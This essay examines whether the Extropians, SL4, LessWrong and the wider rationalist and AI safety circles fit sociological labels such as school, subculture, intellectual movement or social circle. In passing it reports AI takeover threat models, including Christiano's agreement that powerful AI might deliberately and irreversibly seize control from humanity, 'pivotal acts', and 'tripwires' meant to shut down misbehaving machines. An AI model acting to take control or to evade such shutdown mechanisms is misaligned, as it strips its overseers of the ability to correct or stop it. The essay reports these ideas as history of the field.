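According to Harvey, Crane describes a school as a group that accepts a leader's ideas uncritically, refuses outside judgement, has its own journal and expels people who deviate. The Extropians, SL4 and LessWrong plainly had their own outlets, so whether they were schools depends on the other three features.

The best evidence for uncritical acceptance is the status of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The EA Forum's history of LessWrong describes them as collections of posts to read "in a specific order", which makes them more like a course than a literature. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, told Asterisk that rationalists "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". She knew people from two of the groups that went badly wrong, so she may have been describing the worst cases.

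The reception of Karnofsky's criticism in May 2012 does not fit this picture well. According to the Alignment Forum's short biography *Holden Karnofsky*, his post became LessWrong's most upvoted article up to then. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, replied in the comments on the post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that the objections were generally either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. He put the argument about tool AI in the second group. Disciples would be unlikely to upvote an attack on their leader's organisation. But one commenter remarked that members had been raising most of these points for some time, so some voters may have been waiting for a respected outsider to make them.

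Ten years later Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. In June 2022 Paul Christiano, who had written a paper with him after the 2012 workshop, answered with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. Christiano began with 19 points of agreement, the first being that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly taking control from humanity. He then listed more than twenty disagreements and called some of Yudkowsky's conclusions "wildly overconfident". He accused Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get the first critical attempt right with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from experiments before it. Christiano accepted the first claim but rejected the second because researchers can study smaller failures in advance. He also expected AI to improve itself gradually, by doing the kind of research people do,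 and to become useful for safety work before it became catastrophically dangerous.

*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, which a member wrote for the forum's yearly review of older posts, treats the two men as representatives of two directions in a continuing debate. A group with two rival authorities does not fit Crane's description of disciples well. But both sides accept Christiano's first point, and anyone who rejected it would belong to neither.

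Christiano was also well known in his own right. Another member complained on the forum that Yudkowsky's posts told everyone except a few established figures to keep quiet, even if they thought they had a solution. So open disagreement among famous members is weak evidence of how free the others felt to disagree.

Yudkowsky did little to run the group that had formed around his essays. According to the EA Forum, he turned to writing mainly fiction in about 2013, when Scott Alexander also started his own blog. The LessWrong Wiki suggests that Alexander became the most influential figure who remained. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who wrote the Asterisk article, adds that Yudkowsky has stayed out of efforts to organise the community, from its first shared house to the company that now hosts the forum. Crane did not say whether a school can continue after its leader loses interest in leading it,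 as this group had to if it was a school.

The institute's record on outside judgement is mixed. In October 2013 Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky met three critics: Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Karnofsky opens the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), by explaining that the three critics often talk about how bad the institute's strategy seems, although he doesn't really know what its staff are doing or why. The institute then published an account of the meeting on its own website, which people who reject outside validation do not usually do.

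However, Karnofsky's advice moved donors' money, which gave the institute a good reason to listen. He also already took the subject seriously. In June 2010 he declined to support the institute but thought it a shame that many people laughed off the risks of AI (GiveWell, 2010). Crane meant referees from other research areas, who might not have cared whether the group's problem was ever solved. The institute seldom faced critics of that kind before 2015.

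The last mark is expulsion. Yudkowsky banned Loosemore from SL4 during an argument with him, which fits Crane's comparison with religious sects quite well. In 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post in which a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew about it and failed to help create it. He kept the topic off the forum for several years because he thought such ideas could harm the people who read them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) cites studies by Beth Singler, a scholar of religion and AI, that treat this thought experiment as implicitly religious. Deleting an idea because it might be dangerous is different from deleting it because it is unorthodox, but both make it unavailable to readers who want to examine it.

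A more recent ban is harder to classify. In August 2025 Oliver Habryka, LessWrong's head administrator, announced in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he was excluding a long-standing critic for three years. He had spent around a hundred hours almost every year for seven years trying to teach Achmiz to comment well. His explanation, about fifty minutes long in the audio version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), includes sections on whether readers could just ignore Achmiz and whether a ban needs "some kind of justice process". Achmiz replied that he had not failed to understand anything, but disagreed with the moderators about the proper rules and norms for a discussion forum. Another member wrote in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* that they could think of no one better at exposing a lack of rigour, and argued that the ban contradicted the forum's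 stated values.

Crane's sects expel people quickly, and for unorthodox views on any issue. This expulsion took seven years, and the quarrel was about manners and procedure more than AI, which was hardly involved. But LessWrong's main subject is how to reason, so a dispute over how harshly members may question one another is close to a dispute over doctrine. Members could publish their protests on the same forum, which counts in the moderators' favour.

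Crane's comparison with sects fits some of the small groups around the community better than it fits LessWrong. Asterisk counts perhaps half a dozen such groups with very strange beliefs, including the Zizians, whom it connects with six violent deaths. Members of another group, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, gave one man a great deal of control because he supposedly understood their shared framework best. The comparison is incomplete even for these small groups, since people from a third, Leverage Research, insisted that no single person was to blame and that the harmful habits had developed among the researchers themselves.

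The label "school" draws attention to authority and fear of exclusion, which Crane's table of choices could not capture. But it wrongly implies that the ideas came from the leader alone. Yudkowsky took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and Vinge, and he developed his account of it partly in argument with Hanson.

### Subculture

Claude Fischer, an American sociologist, argued in 1975 that cities produce subcultures by bringing a critical mass of like-minded people within reach of one another. He used "subculture" to mean, roughly, the beliefs, norms and customs of a distinct network of people within a larger society. If one person in 100,000 wants to talk about superintelligence, a town of 50,000 will probably have no such person, but a city of five million will have about fifty, enough for a regular meeting and a newsletter. Among 100 million internet users there would be a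 thousand, and an email list can put them in touch without anyone moving.

Fischer's theory explains the Extropians list better than Crane's model does, because her rural sociologists already had colleagues at work. It also allows for the later growth of shared houses and a conference centre around San Francisco, since a large enough group can support its own institutions.

Fischer expected friction between groups to make each of them more intense. LessWrong has attracted organised mockery, mainly on the Reddit forum r/sneerclub. *Most smart and skilled people are outside of the EA* lists 19,000 subscribers for r/sneerclub and 7,500 for r/lesswrong. The gap means less than it seems to, because LessWrong's members have their own site and little need for Reddit. The forum for Alexander's blog had 64,000 subscribers, but for several years it hosted political arguments that drew in many outsiders.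 Crane's questionnaire could not have detected hostility towards a group.

In *Rethinking Subculture* (1979), Gary Fine and Sherryl Kleinman criticised sociologists for defining subcultures by a group's values or central themes, and for confusing a set of people with the culture they share. They described subcultures as spreading through linked groups. Some people belong to several groups, others have acquaintances elsewhere or hold positions that involve passing on information, and the media reach people with no personal contact. People then adopt a group's habits because they identify with it.

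Most of these channels connected the circles. Hanson, Finney and Dai belonged to more than one, and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel reached people who had never heard of any of them. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* likewise describes LessWrong as one of many "hubs" in a wider networked culture. That culture also includes accelerationism, whose supporters want AI to advance faster. Nous Research, a company connected with accelerationism, calls itself "The AI Accelerator Company". People who share much of a culture can therefore want opposite things from it, and Yudkowsky, who founded SL4, had himself once wanted to hasten the Singularity.

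The distinction between people and culture also explains why members define themselves in two ways. In 2016 Alexander described the rationalist community as people who had met through reading LessWrong and tended to spend time together, according to the LessWrong Wiki. EA Forum's *Rationality community* instead lists the community's interests, including cognitive bias, existential risk and Bayesian ideas about knowledge. A reader in Brazil who has absorbed the Sequences but knows no other members might meet only the second definition, while a Berkeley programmer's partner who knows everybody but has no interest in the ideas might meet only the first.

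*Rationalist community*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, reports that people who have drifted from the usual beliefs often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent" or "post-rationalist". In Fine and Kleinman's terms, they kept much of the culture and gave up some of the identification. Crane's authors probably would not have described themselves by their distance from diffusion research. Labels like these show that membership had become part of how people saw themselves, which the idea of an invisible college does not cover.

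The drawback of the subculture label is that it treats everything a group passes on alike. Fine and Kleinman's examples were youth subcultures, and their account applies as well to the spread of a catchphrase as to that of a theorem. It cannot separate people who worked on a problem from people who enjoyed hearing about it, which Crane's method was designed to do.

### What "epistemic" adds

No published study seems to call these circles an "epistemic subculture". The nearest published terms are "epistemic community" and "epistemic culture", which *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies to the later field, and "subculture", which Brennan uses in passing. "Epistemic subculture" is descriptive and has no settled definition, but it can reasonably mean a group set apart from the surrounding society by its own vocabulary, norms and standards for a good argument. "Epistemic"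 is a useful adjective because few subcultures claim to have found a better way of working out what is true.

LessWrong's members make that claim, and they have habits to match. They state beliefs as probabilities and make bets. This leaves a record that can later embarrass a member, and it shows who was wrong more clearly than most academic disputes do. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano cited a public registry of bets to show that Yudkowsky had wrongly expected physicists to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. He also wondered whether Yudkowsky should have lost "Bayes points" (credit for assigning high probabilities to what then happened) over recent progress in language models.

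Asterisk describes two further norms. "Taking ideas seriously" means noticing everything that follows from a belief and acting on it, and "agency" means pursuing one's goals even by unusual or rule-breaking means. Brennan thinks these norms helped rationalists reach correct views early in the Covid-19 pandemic, but that they are dangerous together, because somebody who acts on every implication of a mistaken theory can do real harm. The harm from a scientist's mistaken theory is usually limited to a bad paper.

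The private vocabulary saves time among people who know it. A "pivotal act" is a single drastic step by which the first group with a safe, powerful AI would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. Christiano could reject the idea in a few sentences because his readers knew the term. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* lists shared jargon and close-knit networks among the sources of the AI safety community's influence. Jargon also makes it harder for outsiders to object, since they have to learn the words first.

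Specialists in finite groups, the algebra topic Crane studied, also have rules of argument, a technical vocabulary and texts that every newcomer reads. By those criteria alone, they would be an epistemic subculture too. But mathematicians learn their standards from an established discipline, while many rationalists think the established standards are faulty. Taylor described a belief among them that "mainstream epistemology is really bad", including the ordinary habit of trusting experts. A group needs some such disagreement with the surrounding society to count as a subculture.

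A researcher could test the claim by comparing how often people state a numerical probability on LessWrong and on a general science forum, and by checking whether members do it more the longer they stay. If newcomers did it as often as long-standing members, the forum would be attracting people who already had the habit, not teaching it. The Extropians were interested in betting on scientific claims and might show an early form of the same pattern. SL4 is the weakest case because its shock levels ranked ideas by how much they disturbed people, which measures a listener's composure and has little to do with whether an argument is sound.

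### Scientific or intellectual movement

Scott Frickel and Neil Gross thought that scholars who want to change a field behave somewhat like political campaigners. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) sets out to explain when movements of such scholars emerge, gain prestige and become stable. It defines a movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme despite resistance from other scholars. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's detailed notes on the article, it follows that people whose ideas meet no resistance are doing ordinary science and do not need a movement.

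The theory has an unexpected connection with LessWrong. Muehlhauser headed an institute that wanted to change how AI researchers thought, and he took an interest in how other people had made such changes. In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), he summarised the theory for the institute's readers and asked Frickel who, apart from other sociologists, might use this kind of research. Frickel thought the most obvious users were academics who wanted to change the direction of their field. In his view, ideas win when their champions build networks and alliances, and being the best new idea is not enough.

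On the definition alone, the Extropians hardly qualify, because they had no programme for changing a discipline and spent most of their time on other subjects. Yudkowsky's supporters on SL4 had a programme, but it was to build a Friendly AI themselves. By 2014 the institute fit the definition much better, since it wanted researchers to accept the control of future machines as a technical problem worth their time.

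Frickel and Gross offer four conditions that make a movement more likely to emerge or succeed. The first is that high-status intellectuals have grievances against the main intellectual tendencies of the day. Breaking with colleagues can damage a career, and established scholars with secure positions are best able to take the risk. *R5* gives the example of Harold Garfinkel, whose opposition to the leading sociological theorist Talcott Parsons led to a new approach called ethnomethodology.

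The circles had the grievance but not the status. Yudkowsky complained for years that people building AI ignored the danger, but he had no university post. Vinge and Hanson had posts in other subjects. Good had the necessary standing in 1965, but no movement followed. By 2011 the circles had at least one sympathiser closer to the work. In GiveWell (2011), a record of a conversation with Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn quotes Moshe Looks as having told a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Tallinn describes Looks as Google's lead developer of artificial general intelligence. However, Tallinn was making the case for the institute, and one friendly remark does not amount to a revolt of senior professors.

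A defender could reply that the theory is only about what is more likely, so one exception does not refute it. Its reasoning also suggests why this exception happened. High status matters because dissent can damage a career, and amateurs run little of that risk. Finney could write about posthumans in the evening without endangering his job as a programmer. Amateurs can therefore start an argument that an untenured lecturer would avoid, though they will find it much harder to get the profession to listen.

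Another defence is to date the movement later. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, and Transformer counts him and Bostrom among the handful of established academics who brought the subject to mainstream researchers. On this reading, the movement emerged when Frickel and Gross would expect it to, and the three circles supplied its ideas and some of its first recruits. That is plausible but too convenient, because anyone can make a movement fit the condition by dating it from the arrival of its first famous supporter.

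The second condition is access to resources, mainly money and opportunities to publish. The circles had little of either at first. Karnofsky declined to recommend the institute in 2010 and again in 2012, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy, the foundation he then led, gave it $500,000 despite reservations about its research. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross also expect a successful movement to win secure academic posts for its members. AI safety has only partly done so. Transformer reports that US government funding agencies have limited interest in alignment research, and that much of the work takes place in companies and charities. If the field keeps growing there, it will have succeeded in a way the theory treats as secondary.

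Frickel and Gross count personal networks, which they call "invisible colleges", among a movement's organisational resources. A movement can therefore contain an invisible college, so the two labels are compatible. The college may also exist before the movement does, or never turn into one.

Recruitment is the third condition. A movement does better if its members have places to spend time with possible recruits, usually university departments with graduate students. LessWrong provided such a place without a department. It also led to closer contact in places such as Benton House, which Asterisk describes as a shared house intended to recruit talented young rationalists. Mike Blume arrived there depressed and unemployed, and learned to program partly because he believed that the future of the world depended on it. But contact did not always persuade people. In 2010 Karnofsky announced that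 he would attend the Singularity Summit and was open to changing his mind, and two years later he published his criticism.

The fourth condition is framing, which means presenting the movement's ideas in a way that suits the people it wants to win over. SL4's name did this badly because it implied that outsiders were probably not ready for the discussion. The institute dropped "Singularity" from its name in 2013. Russell found a more effective frame by comparing AI with civil engineering, where nobody treats keeping bridges up as a separate subject. An engineer could then accept safety as part of doing the job well, without first becoming a transhumanist. Frickel and Gross add that movements tell stories about their own origins, which is a reason to be careful with the many histories that members of the circles have written.

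Of the three labels, "movement" is the most useful for studying money, recruitment and conflict with the mainstream, but it is less useful for tracing how particular ideas spread. In his 2011 conversation with Karnofsky, Tallinn said he would like to see work on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down a machine if it began to behave unexpectedly. Someone studying a movement would notice a donor explaining to an adviser what research he wanted, while someone studying an invisible college would ask who gave Tallinn the idea and who picked it up from him.

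### The social circle

Crane compared her results to Kadushin's social circle, a looser concept that also focuses on contact but does not require members to publish. Chubin favoured a version called the "cultural circle", which attracts people who share an intellectual goal such as science. He thought researchers often belonged to two or three of these circles at once and moved on from them during their careers.

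The email lists and the forum are too formal to be circles themselves. LessWrong even had an official leader. According to the LessWrong Wiki, a member called Vaniver became its "benevolent dictator for life" during the revival of 2016–2017 and chose Habryka to build the present site. The people around the forum fit the term much better, and Alexander's definition of the rationalist community is close to Kadushin's definition of a circle.

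Professional and personal ties also overlap in AI safety. Transformer suggests that it would be hard to find a safety researcher near San Francisco without close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at one of the big AI companies. Rumours, job offers and unfinished arguments can spread very quickly through such a network.

"Social circle" is the easiest of these labels to justify, because it requires only that some members know one another and that the group has no constitution. A social circle also has no ranks, so someone who only attends the community's summer barbecue belongs as fully as Christiano does, though other researchers have learned a good deal more from him.
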